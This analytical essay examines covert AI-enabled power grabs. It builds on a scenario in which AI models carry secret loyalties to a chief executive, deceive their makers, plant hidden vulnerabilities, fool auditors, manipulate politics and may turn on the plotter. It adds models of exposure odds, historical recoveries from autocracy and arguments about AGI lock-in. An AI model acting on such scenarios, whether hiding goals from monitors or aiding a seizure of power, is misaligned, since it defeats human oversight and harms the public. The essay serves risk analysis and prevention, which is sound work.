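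By late 2028, Agent-5 is designing AI for the Pentagon's autonomous weapons and hiding vulnerabilities in the code. A friend of the chief executive wins the presidency and appoints him as a special adviser. The chief executive could now probably stage a military coup, but the AI Futures Project thinks he would avoid one because it would cause needless turmoil, even with a superintelligence helping him. In another footnote, it suggests how he could become president without an election, following Gerald Ford's route in 1974. The vice-president resigns over a scandal that Agent-5 has found or invented, the president nominates the chief executive as his replacement, and then the president must leave office too.

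In its scenario, the AI Futures Project assumes that OpenBrain has a commanding lead and a power-hungry chief executive. It also assumes that developers can reliably give AI systems the goals they intend, but that nobody can confidently check what goals a system has. The forecasters acknowledge that these last two assumptions are in tension, since it is unclear how developers could be sure they had set the right goal without being able to check it.

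The chief executive has the same difficulty, because a loyal AI that puts him in power looks, from the outside, just like a disloyal one that is using him and will turn on him later. One reader added that a model able to hide a loyalty from the company's monitors could hide other goals too. If he has misjudged Agent-4, it is in Bostrom's covert phase and is using him, and it may already be too late for him to stop it.

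The team's guesses of 2% to 20% for a chief executive becoming dictator assume no AI takeover, so the overall chance is lower. If, for illustration, an AI takeover had a 30% chance, the range would be 1.4% to 14%. The guesses also cover only a chief executive who rules alone, and the AI Futures Project says the probability would be higher if it included small groups.

### Tampering or deployment

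The AI Futures Project puts the decisive moment at the tampering, while Forethought's account of secretly loyal weapons puts it at their wide deployment. Forethought also warns that the crucial time to prevent a secret loyalty may come long before the army buys anything, but a plot can still be stopped after that time has passed. For example, a ministry could miss the loyalty in a June audit, learn of it from a leak in September and still cancel the delivery in October.

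"Winning position" is also ambiguous. It could mean only that the plot will probably succeed if nobody finds out. In that case N(t), the chance of stopping it without exposure, is low, but exposure might still make stopping it much more likely. Suppose that N is 10% in December 2027, when an employee tells the Oversight Committee about the permissions he granted in August. The committee could stop using Agent-4, go back to a model saved before August and ask a rival company to check that model. OpenBrain's rivals are only three to six months behind and still have their own computers. If these measures gave the committee an even chance of stopping the plot, exposure would raise the chance by 40 percentage points, and the plot would be well short of the point of no return.

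The story never tests this, because nobody leaks anything. The AI Futures Project says that government oversight arrives too late, but the officials who arrive don't know that anything is wrong. When the rival chief executives become suspicious in 2028, they have no evidence.

By then the employee's evidence would be worth much less, because OpenBrain has taken over its rivals' computers, Agent-5 can fool every auditor, and officials consider it unthinkable to give up their best AI while racing China. Judging by the story's events, the point of no return probably comes when OpenBrain absorbs its rivals, roughly seven months after the chief executive first discusses the plan with Agent-3. That is after the tampering but before the deployment of any loyal weapon.

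One argument for August is that Agent-4 would read the employee's message before the committee did. It could then alter the logs he cited, advise each member to ignore him and search for anyone else who might talk. The employee also may not know what he helped with, since he thought he was assisting a spy hunt. These are good objections if Agent-4 is as capable as the story requires. They are weaker if the employee takes a printed record to someone who doesn't consult Agent-4, and if the rivals can find the loyalty in a stored copy of the model.

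Banerjee and Aarne's story of the corrupted coding model also suggests that tampering can be reversed, since the government and industry can still rewrite the affected software. But they have time to do so because nobody in the story is about to take over the government.

### Could AI steer politics so reliably?

After the tampering, the chief executive's success depends largely on politics. Agent-5 writes his speeches, advises him on his appearance and tells him what to post. It helps other ambitious people in the same ways, but slightly less well, and occasionally sabotages his rivals at a crucial moment. It also adjusts social media so that people see more good news about him and less bad. Readers of the story argued about whether such small interventions could put one man in charge of a country.

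One critic guessed that they would multiply his odds of success by ten at most. If he starts with a 1% chance, for example, his odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by ten gives 10 to 99, or about a 9% chance. Agent-5 would have to multiply his odds by 99 to give him an even chance. The critic thought his starting chance was low enough that he would still be likely to fail.

The story's author replied that the chief executive starts with power and prestige, and could get the credit for the benefits that Agent-5 seems to bring. If this gives him a 10% chance of taking over, or odds of 1 to 9, the same tenfold increase raises the odds to 10 to 9, a chance of about 53%. Help that would do little for an unknown candidate could therefore be enough for a famous businessman. The critic answered that this would be a very different story, and said that a 10% chance without any secret loyalty would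 be alarming enough and the loyalty would be a distraction.

They also disagreed about how good Agent-5 is at politics. The critic assumed it was only somewhat better than people until another reader pointed out that *AI 2027* makes it wildly superhuman at both politics and forecasting by the end of 2027. The critic then accepted that the manipulation would probably work, but added that some people doubt AI will acquire such "magical" abilities so soon. Another reader thought the level of an excellent human politician would be enough because Agent-5 consists of millions of copies working together, just as a million expert robot fighters might defeat an army that a single robot could beat only if it were astonishingly good.

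There is little evidence for this kind of influence. Another reader objected that the extensive research on nudging large groups of people doesn't show that an AI could get a particular senator to cast a particular vote. One answer was that Agent-4 wouldn't need to persuade anyone inside the company, because it could bias the experiments managers rely on to make decisions. Small pushes might also be enough when a decision is close. The same reader thought OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned within days, could have gone differently.

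The critic's doubts about secrecy apply most directly to the early date. The critic argued that it is hard to shift the balance of power far without the losers noticing, and that even TikTok could never have put a candidate friendly to the Chinese Communist Party into office. To have large effects, an AI would have to manipulate people fairly openly and then discredit anyone who complained. In that case the chief executive would still need secrecy during the 2028 election, because proof that Agent-5 had rigged people's feeds could make his ally lose the presidency.

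The August date therefore requires Agent-5 either to win through influence too slight for anyone to prove or to be so powerful that proof wouldn't matter. An earlier draft had a military coup, but the author replaced it after deciding that an AI able to defeat the human army with robots could probably find a less heavy-handed way to take power. That is a reasonable argument about a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the outcome was settled while Agent-4 was still new.

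### When the government steps in first

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, according to the AI Futures Project, the government "semi-nationalized AI before the point of no return". Events up to then, summarised in Knowt's study notes on the scenario, are the same in both endings. In September 2027, tests show that Agent-4 is deceiving its makers. In October, the *New York Times* publishes a leak, Congress issues subpoenas, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to pause.

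In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to continue, and Agent-4 makes Agent-5 loyal to itself. In the slowdown ending, according to TBPN Digest, outside researchers join the company, which switches to AI designs whose reasoning people can read, so they can catch misalignment as it emerges. They build a superintelligence that serves a committee of company leaders and government officials.

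Both endings follow the same leak, so exposure in October 2027 can still change the outcome but doesn't guarantee a good one. If two of the six members who voted to continue had changed their minds, the vote would have gone the other way.

Both this committee and the one in the chief executive's story start work in the last few months of 2027. But in *AI 2027* no executive has tampered with the AI for his own benefit, and tests catch the misbehaving AI. The slowdown ending therefore gives little reason to expect a government to act in time to stop a plotter. One critic of *AI 2027* also thought this ending relied on wildly optimistic miracles.

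The AI Futures Project gives one reason a government might intervene early enough. If it proves hard to give AI systems the right goals, a government may have to coordinate a slowdown while researchers solve the problem, and officials inside the companies would make a secret plot harder. A power grab by a chief executive is therefore more likely if the problem turns out to be fairly easy.

An early intervention can also help someone seize power. Three of Forethought's five stories begin with the government centralising AI, and OpenBrain's chief executive relies on the government to eliminate his rivals. The AI Futures Project considers the committee's extreme power in its slowdown ending undesirable, and a reader asked for another story in which the committee's members fight over that power. Forethought advises against centralisation unless other risks make it necessary. If the government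 does centralise AI, Forethought wants courts and legislative committees to oversee the project, ideally together with allied countries.

American officials did begin to intervene in 2026. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim writes that the government had to decide, perhaps for the first time, who should have access to dangerous AI capabilities, and complains that it was making up the rules as it went along. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, describes a voluntary arrangement that gives the government 30 days to test a model. Developers can apparently release the model even if officials still have concerns. But the administration also suddenly restricted access to Anthropic's models, citing vague national security concerns, so it may not always wait for the tests.

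Testing before public release would not have stopped OpenBrain's chief executive, because Agent-4 was already loyal to him when the company began using it internally. Officials would have needed to monitor its training. A president who can decide alone who may use the most dangerous AI is closer to having the exclusive access he needs in Forethought's hacking scenario.

### What the date does to the odds

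A plotter who needs secrecy for a month is much safer than one who needs it for more than a year. Suppose that a plot has a constant exposure rate of 0.5 a year. The chance that it remains hidden for T years is then

exp(−0.5T)

The rate is invented, and only the comparison between the dates matters. Counting starts in July 2027, when OpenBrain's chief executive first discusses the plan with Agent-3. If responders also need two months to act after exposure, a leak in the last two months before the point of no return comes too late.

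| Point of no return | Months since July 2027 | Chance that the plot is still hidden | Chance that exposure fails to come in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering, August 2027 | 1 | 96% | 100% |
| OpenBrain absorbs its rivals, about February 2028 | 7 | 75% | 81% |
| Deployment in the military, late 2028 | 16 | 51% | 56% |

If the point of no return falls in August, exposure cannot come in time, because responders would not be ready until September even if someone leaked the first conversation on the day it took place. If it falls in late 2028, a leak at any time in the first 14 months is early enough. The plotters have a 56% chance of escaping exposure for that long (exp(−0.5 × 14/12)). In the other 44% of cases, they would have to give up their plans or face a response.

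The number of months also depends on how fast AI improves. Stix and colleagues give an example in which automated research raises the yearly gain in AI training efficiency from threefold to ninefold, so that a year's progress takes six months. Without a speed-up of that size, everything might take OpenBrain twice as long. The chance of keeping the plot hidden until the weapons were in place would then fall from 51% to 26%, while the chance of hiding it until the tampering was complete would only fall from 96% to 92%. The AI Futures Project says its story should carry over to slower timelines. That may be true of the sequence of events, but the chief executive would be less likely to keep the plot hidden for long enough.

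The exposure rate is unlikely to stay constant. After August, the AI systems meant to report suspicious behaviour are loyal to the plotter. If this reduced the rate to 0.05 a year, the chance of the plot staying hidden for all 16 months would rise to 90%, so a later point of no return would hardly help the defenders. But using Agent-5 across the government and army brings in Pentagon testers and many other people who might notice something. If the rate stayed at 0.5 for six months and then doubled, the chance of the plot staying hidden would be 34%.

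Protection for whistleblowers would help far more if the later date is right. If it raised the exposure rate tenfold, to 5 a year, a plotter who needed 16 months would escape timely exposure only about 0.3% of the time. A plotter who needed one month would still always escape it, because responders would still need two. To stop that plotter, responders would have to act within days, or someone would have to make the tampering harder. The AI Futures Project recommends monitoring everyone at an AI company, including executives, with systems that nobody can tamper with and that ideally no single person or AI fully understands. It also suggests requiring the AI used inside a company to follow the model spec, so that a chief executive could not get Agent-3 to help.

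## Whether seized power can be reversed later

After the point of no return, exposing the plot no longer helps stop the plotters from entrenching themselves, but an election, a mutiny or a fatal stroke may still remove them years later. In Venezuela, for example, proof of election fraud did not bring down Maduro, but he was in American custody 17 months after the election. How much people should count on a later removal depends on how often such regimes have fallen and whether the same causes could still bring down a regime with automated armies and offices.

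### After the first week

Powell and Thyne count a coup as a success once the plotters have held power for seven days, but what happens after that varies widely. Argentina's generals took over in 1966 and gave way to an elected government in 1973, but other generals seized power in 1976. A second coup doesn't necessarily undo the first. In Mali, officers overthrew the president in August 2020, and nine months later the colonel who had led them overthrew the interim leaders too.

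The regime that followed Ghana's coup of 31 December 1981 lasted much longer. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) describes how Jerry Rawlings, an air force officer, ruled relatively unopposed for over a decade and reshaped the country's institutions, so that a return to the old system became less and less feasible. Ghana began to move towards democracy in 1992, when competitive elections returned, but Rawlings won that year's presidential election and stayed in office for about eight more years, until 2001.

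These cases are too few and too different to give a typical lifespan for a regime that begins with a coup. There is better evidence on how often countries recover when democracy declines, whether a coup or an elected leader's slower methods caused the decline.

### Counting recoveries

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg scores countries from 0 to 1 on an Electoral Democracy Index, which covers free elections, free speech and freedom of association. Nord and colleagues looked for democratic turnarounds, which they define as a substantial fall in this score closely followed by a substantial rise in reaction to it. In Zambia, for instance, two successive presidents restricted protest and free expression, and by 2021 the second, Edgar Lungu, looked secure. But the opposition had been mobilising out of sight, and it won that year's election.

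Nord and colleagues found 98 cases in 65 countries between 1900 and 2022 in which a decline in democracy turned around. These make up 48% of all declines, and 70% of those in the last 30 years. In 93% of the turnarounds, the country ended up about as democratic as before the decline or more so. The published version of the study (2025), which calls the turnarounds U-turns, gives slightly higher figures for the share of declines that turned around: 52% overall and 73% in the last 30 years.

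Many of the countries had lost democracy in the meantime. Of the 44 turnarounds that started in a democracy, 39 included a period of authoritarian rule, and nearly all of those countries became democracies again. This overstates the chance of recovery, because a list of turnarounds leaves out the countries that never recovered. V-Dem included those countries in a later brief and found that 54% of the democracies that broke down in the last 30 years were restored through a U-turn. That figure is a more useful starting estimate for a country whose government has just fallen to plotters.

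The study's time limit has the opposite effect. A rise counts only if it starts within five years of the end of the decline, so a country that recovers after a long dictatorship isn't counted as a turnaround. Nord and colleagues exclude Ghana for this reason. They name fascist Italy, Pinochet's Chile and the Philippines under Marcos as examples of durable authoritarian regimes, yet these lasted only 13 to 21 years. Mussolini's Grand Council turned on him in 1943, after the Allies had landed in Sicily. Marcos fled in 1986 when part of his army changed sides and crowds protected the rebels. Pinochet lost a plebiscite in 1988 and asked the rest of the junta for emergency powers that night, but they refused.

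Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, think the U-turn figures give false hope. A country can make a U-turn without ever being a democracy. Of the 68 cases in which the score returned to roughly its old level, 36 began and ended below 0.5, the minimum for a democracy in their analysis. Recent recoveries also tend not to last. Before 1994, about four in five of the countries that returned to democracy kept their new level for at least five years. Since then only Mali and Malawi have done so, and both had stopped being democracies by the sixth year.

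The article's test of durability is strict. A country fails if its score drops by more than 0.05 within five years, so one that slips from 0.70 to 0.64 fails even though it is still a democracy. The article counts 21 such recoveries since 1994, but five of them ended in 2022, the last year of the data, which is too recent to judge. Two of the other 16 held, which is 12.5%, whereas the article gives 10.5%, but the share is small on either figure.

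Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, also apply a demanding standard. They study 25 countries where elected governments have eroded democracy since 1990, and find that only four regained their original quality of democracy. Three of those four recoveries are less than five years old. *Democratic Resilience in the United States* concludes that few if any recovering countries have returned to their earlier level of democracy.

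Recovery rates of 70% and four in 25 can both be right, because removing a ruler is easier than repairing the damage he did. Voters can remove him in a day, but the judges he appointed stay in office.

### Hungary and Poland

Viktor Orbán governed Hungary for 16 years. He introduced a new constitution, appointed loyalists to the bodies meant to check him and won four elections in a row. In April 2026, the centre-right Tisza party won in a landslide. Its leader, Péter Magyar, had belonged to Orbán's camp until he broke with it over a pardon scandal in 2024.

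Tisza also won two thirds of the seats in parliament, which let it change the constitution. According to AP's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026), within about two months the new government had removed many political appointees, suspended the news service of public television and radio, and closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's opponents saw as a tool for intimidating critics.

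On 13 July parliament voted 139 to 6 for an amendment ending the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Orbán's party had put in office. The presidency is mostly ceremonial, but the president can delay a government's plans by sending bills to the Constitutional Court. Parliament has 199 members, according to Dawn's *Hungary's parliament okays amendment to oust president*, so the amendment needed 133 votes for a two-thirds majority and got six more than it needed.

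Besides removing Hungary's president, the amendment restored a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges. According to Zaikova's *The Hungarian Parliament has removed the president*, this would force out four of them, including the court's president, Péter Polt. Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* adds that the amendment abolished the Fiscal Council's veto, created an office to recover public assets and reduced the number of laws that require a two-thirds majority to change.

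Sulyok had refused to resign and said the procedure violated the separation of powers. He had asked the Venice Commission, a European panel that advises on constitutional law, to assess the amendment. But he signed it and stepped down within a week. The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026) reports that he felt he had no choice because he respected the letter of the law.

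Some of the critics were not Orbán supporters. Digi24 reports that Amnesty International thought Sulyok was entitled to a fair procedure, and that Human Rights Watch was reminded of Orbán's own constitutional tinkering. The amendment also bars anyone who has served 12 years in parliament from standing again, which ends the parliamentary career of the opposition's caucus leader. András Baka, a former Supreme Court president whose term Orbán's government had cut short, thought Magyar's approach was justified if it led to a new constitutional order. Magyar promised to start drafting a new constitution with the public in the autumn. Baka's condition will not be met until that constitution exists and binds Tisza too.

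Poland's Law and Justice party governed for eight years, half as long as Orbán, but its successors have found its changes harder to undo. After taking power in 2015, it refused to recognise judges the previous parliament had chosen for the Constitutional Tribunal and appointed its own instead. Those appointments were still in place when Donald Tusk's coalition won the 2023 election. Bianchi and colleagues report that the Tribunal then hindered Tusk's attempt to free the public media from party control. Parliament passed his government's two bills to reform the Tribunal, but President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, tried to block them with his veto and the Tribunal's own authority.

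Tusk's coalition had 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house. Overriding a presidential veto takes three fifths of the votes, or 276 if everyone votes, so it was 28 short. The June 2025 presidential election could have given Tusk a friendlier president, but Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supported, narrowly won. Somer and McCoy still count Poland among their four recoveries, though not yet as a sustained one.

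The number of seats mattered more than how long the old rulers had governed. Orbán had made his system hard to change for any party with fewer than 133 seats, but Hungary's electoral rules give the largest party a big bonus. Those rules gave him 133 seats with about 45% of the vote in 2014, and they favoured his opponents in 2026. In Poland, Tusk had to choose between following the law slowly, while his opponents' appointees obstructed him, and breaking it to remove them. Bianchi and colleagues point out that breaking the law would weaken the rules he wanted to restore.

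After an AI power grab, some of the old ruler's remaining appointees would be AI systems. A system secretly loyal to the old ruler has no retirement age, and a new government might not know which ministries it runs. Sulyok signed away his own job because he thought the law bound him. A secretly loyal system would not defer to the law in this way, and could delay a bill to replace it, mislead the people drafting the bill, or warn the old ruler. A landslide like Magyar's would give a new government the votes to replace these systems, but the government would still need a model without secret loyalties to replace them with.

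### What rulers have needed until now

Mussolini, Marcos, Pinochet and Orbán all lost power because other people stopped cooperating with them or accepted a result that went against them. In Hungary, polling staff counted the votes for Tisza, and the police and the army let its leader, Magyar, take office. Nobody can say what they would have done if Orbán had ordered them to stop Magyar, and Orbán could not have been sure either. He had also depended on people like Magyar, who learned how the system worked from the inside and then turned against it.

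Rulers with loyal AI would need far fewer soldiers, officials and workers. How many fewer depends on how much they had automated, since a ruler who had automated only the army would still need officials and workers.

Rulers have also grown old and died. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until his death in November 1975, and Spaniards voted in free elections 19 months later. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls death a natural brake on the persistence of any set of values or power structure, and argues that advanced AI could remove it. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and might have stayed there indefinitely if no one outside the regime interfered.

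AI might also change who a dictator's subjects are. Each generation has held somewhat different values from its parents, which has eventually caused trouble for every regime. MacAskill expects that most beings created after the arrival of human-level AI will be AI systems, and that whoever designs them will choose their preferences. He therefore thinks a dictatorship of that era could do without secret police, since its subjects could be designed to approve of the regime.

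None of these technologies exists in late 2026, but the plotter in a covert AI power grab could take over without them and would only have to stay in power until they were developed.

### The argument that AI could make a regime permanent

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, the physicist C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most careful case that a seizure of power could become irreversible. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any mental task people can. The paper defines a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if its long-run state was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. A single regime that lasts for ever would be one example.

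A dominant power that wanted to preserve a set of rules indefinitely could train an AGI whose goal is to enforce them. The rules could be as complicated as it liked, since an AGI could understand a long constitution at least as well as a court does. The dominant power would then give the AGI the means to enforce the rules, either by letting it run the country or by building every police and military machine to follow the rules and consult the AGI when in doubt. The machines would also have to stop anyone from building rival machines that don't follow the rules.

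The next step is to keep the goal from changing. Human institutions drift because members die and their successors read the founding texts differently. An AGI is a file, so its owners can store copies in many places and compare them. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between weekly checks. A single copy would pick up about eight million errors a week. With seven copies, the owners can restore each bit to the value that most copies have, so an error survives only if at least four copies of the same bit flip in the same week. The chance of this happening anywhere in the file is about 1.5% over a million years, and more copies would lower it further.

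A working AGI has to learn, and learning changes it, so storing the original accurately isn't enough. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest reloading the stored original from time to time to check that the working systems still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

A loyalty passed from one generation of AI to the next would be much more likely to last if each generation were checked against the original. If each transfer has a 90% chance of success and nobody checks, the loyalty will almost certainly be lost within a hundred transfers. If checks against the original catch 99% of the failures and these are corrected, the chance that a given transfer fails unnoticed falls from 10% to 0.1%, and the loyalty has about a 90% chance of surviving a hundred transfers.

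The final step is to remove whatever could disrupt the arrangement from outside. Backups in distant places protect it from natural disasters. A world government, or a power that no other state can challenge, faces no foreign threat. MacAskill adds that new technology won't disrupt a society that has already invented nearly everything there is to invent.

The argument therefore depends on three large assumptions: that someone can give an AGI the intended goal, that the goal stays the same while the AGI learns and acts, and that no outside rival is strong enough to interfere. Digital error correction supports only part of the second. It can preserve every bit of a model, but it can't settle how the model should apply an old rule to a situation its makers never imagined. The stored original will also need to learn how the world has changed before it can judge the newer systems, and this learning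 could change the original too. If it doesn't learn, it may be like a government auditor whose AI is much weaker than the systems it has to inspect.

### Without a world government

MacAskill thinks a single dominant power is reasonably likely in the decades after AGI, but his argument doesn't depend on there being one. A country could impose an AI-enforced constitution on its own territory, and the constitution would last indefinitely if the country could keep its share of world power. Two such countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI to obey it, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to know that the other wasn't cheating. If defence becomes much easier than attack, even hostile states might leave one another alone forever.

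MacAskill is more interested in whether a regime's values last than in whether the regime does. A plotter might lose power after 30 years but have already set the goals of the next century's AI systems. MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in how good the future will be falls by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he says he is not very confident that the events he discusses will happen, but thinks them likely enough to be worth preparing for.

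This broader meaning of lock-in can be confusing when applied to a country where a plotter has just seized the government. If citizens remove her after 30 years, her rule has ended, and in the usual sense of the word she never locked it in. Whether her values outlast her is a separate question, and history offers little guidance on it.

### Reasons for doubt

Rulers often lose power to their own colleagues, as Mussolini did. A small group that seizes a country with AI has to decide whom the machines obey. If each member controls some of them, the members can fight, and the loser may appeal to the public or to a foreign state. If the machines obey only one member, the others have no protection against her, so they might not agree to it. MacAskill's example of a government staffed by AI copies of Stalin assumes that the copies would get along. But Stalin spent much of his career killing colleagues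 he suspected of wanting his job, and each copy would know that about the others. An AI trained to share his goals but not his ambition would be a less exact copy but safer for the regime.

The machines also need instructions for when their leader dies. If they obey one person and no heir, her death leaves an army without a commander. She could name an heir, but the heir would then gain from her early death. Or she could tell the machines to enforce a constitution in place of her orders, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine. This solves the problem of succession, but only if she is willing to be bound by the constitution too. If she keeps the power to change the rules, she may change her mind or be persuaded to, so her rule is less permanent than the argument requires.

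Foreign states with comparable AI are a more serious obstacle. A covert plot gives its leader control of one country, and the others will see what has happened. They could cut off her supply of chips, shelter her opponents or attack before she has fully automated her army. But the raid that removed Maduro took a much stronger army than his, and the plotter's country might have the strongest army. Nuclear weapons already deter most states from removing one another's governments, and an AI-run army might deter them further. Foreign rivals are more likely to keep her from ruling the world than to restore her own citizens' control of their country.

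The economist Robin Hanson goes further in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to an earlier book by MacAskill. He argues that a power that dominated the Earth for a very long time would still face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so whether it could last forever is not really the issue. He may be right, but competition that far off would not help the people living under the regime.

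An AI that helped someone seize power could also end her rule by turning on her. She can't easily tell a loyal system from one that is using her, and the longer she relies on it, the more chances it has to betray her. But this would only replace her with the AI, so people would be no closer to governing themselves. The risk of betrayal matters more before a power grab than after one, because it may deter a plotter who takes it seriously.

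The remaining doubt is whether anyone can forecast so far ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, listed lock-in among the weak points of his case in *Weak point in "most important century"*. He admitted that his treatment was hand-wavy and relied on some informal notes of Riedel's rather than a detailed technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing detail, but it shows only that very long stability may be technically feasible, not that anyone will achieve it.

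Permanent rule would require an extremely low annual risk of collapse. A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting about 14 years. If AI cut the annual risk to 1%, that period would rise to 69 years, and at 0.1% it would be nearly 700. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk would have to be below one in 1.4 million, and a single overlooked weakness could easily push it higher. An AI dictatorship could therefore last far longer than any in history without being close to permanent.

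The annual risk that a regime falls need not stay constant. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. Suppose the annual risk is 5% in the first decade and halves in every decade after that, because the ruler gains better means of control. The regime then has about a 36% chance of never falling. Of the regimes that do fall, nearly two thirds do so in the first ten years. Anyone who hopes to remove a plotter later therefore has more reason to worry about how quickly her position improves in the first few years than about the next million years.

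### Which ways back would remain

The table lists the ways rulers have lost power and what would remain of each if machines loyal to the regime did all the work of soldiers, officials and workers.

| Way of losing power | Example | What it has depended on | After full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Orbán, 2026 | Officials and police who accept the result | Gone, unless the machines enforce election law against the ruler |
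| Defection of soldiers | Marcos, 1986 | Soldiers who can refuse | Gone |
| Public non-cooperation | A military government in Ghana that handed back power | An economy that needs its people | Gone |
| Revolt by colleagues | Mussolini, 1943 | Colleagues with some power of their own | Survives if several people control the machines |
| Death of the ruler | Franco, 1975 | Mortality and an uncertain succession | Survives if the machines obey only one person, and fails if they enforce lasting rules |
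| Foreign force | Maduro, 2026 | A much stronger foreign state | Survives while another state has comparable AI |

Full automation is a long way off, and a plotter could take power well before it. A chief executive whose vehicles control the capital may still rely on human engineers, tax officials and power station staff. While she does, they can strike, defect or let an election go ahead, and the historical record of recovery still applies to some extent. It would apply less each year as she replaced them, so a general strike that might bring her down in the second year could be useless in the tenth.

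Automation closes off the ways of reversing a power grab that ordinary people can use. Voters, conscripts and strikers have often forced a ruler out and won a say in what came next. A rival inside the regime, an heir or an invading army can remove a dictator without giving the public that say. After American forces removed Maduro, for instance, his vice-president took over.
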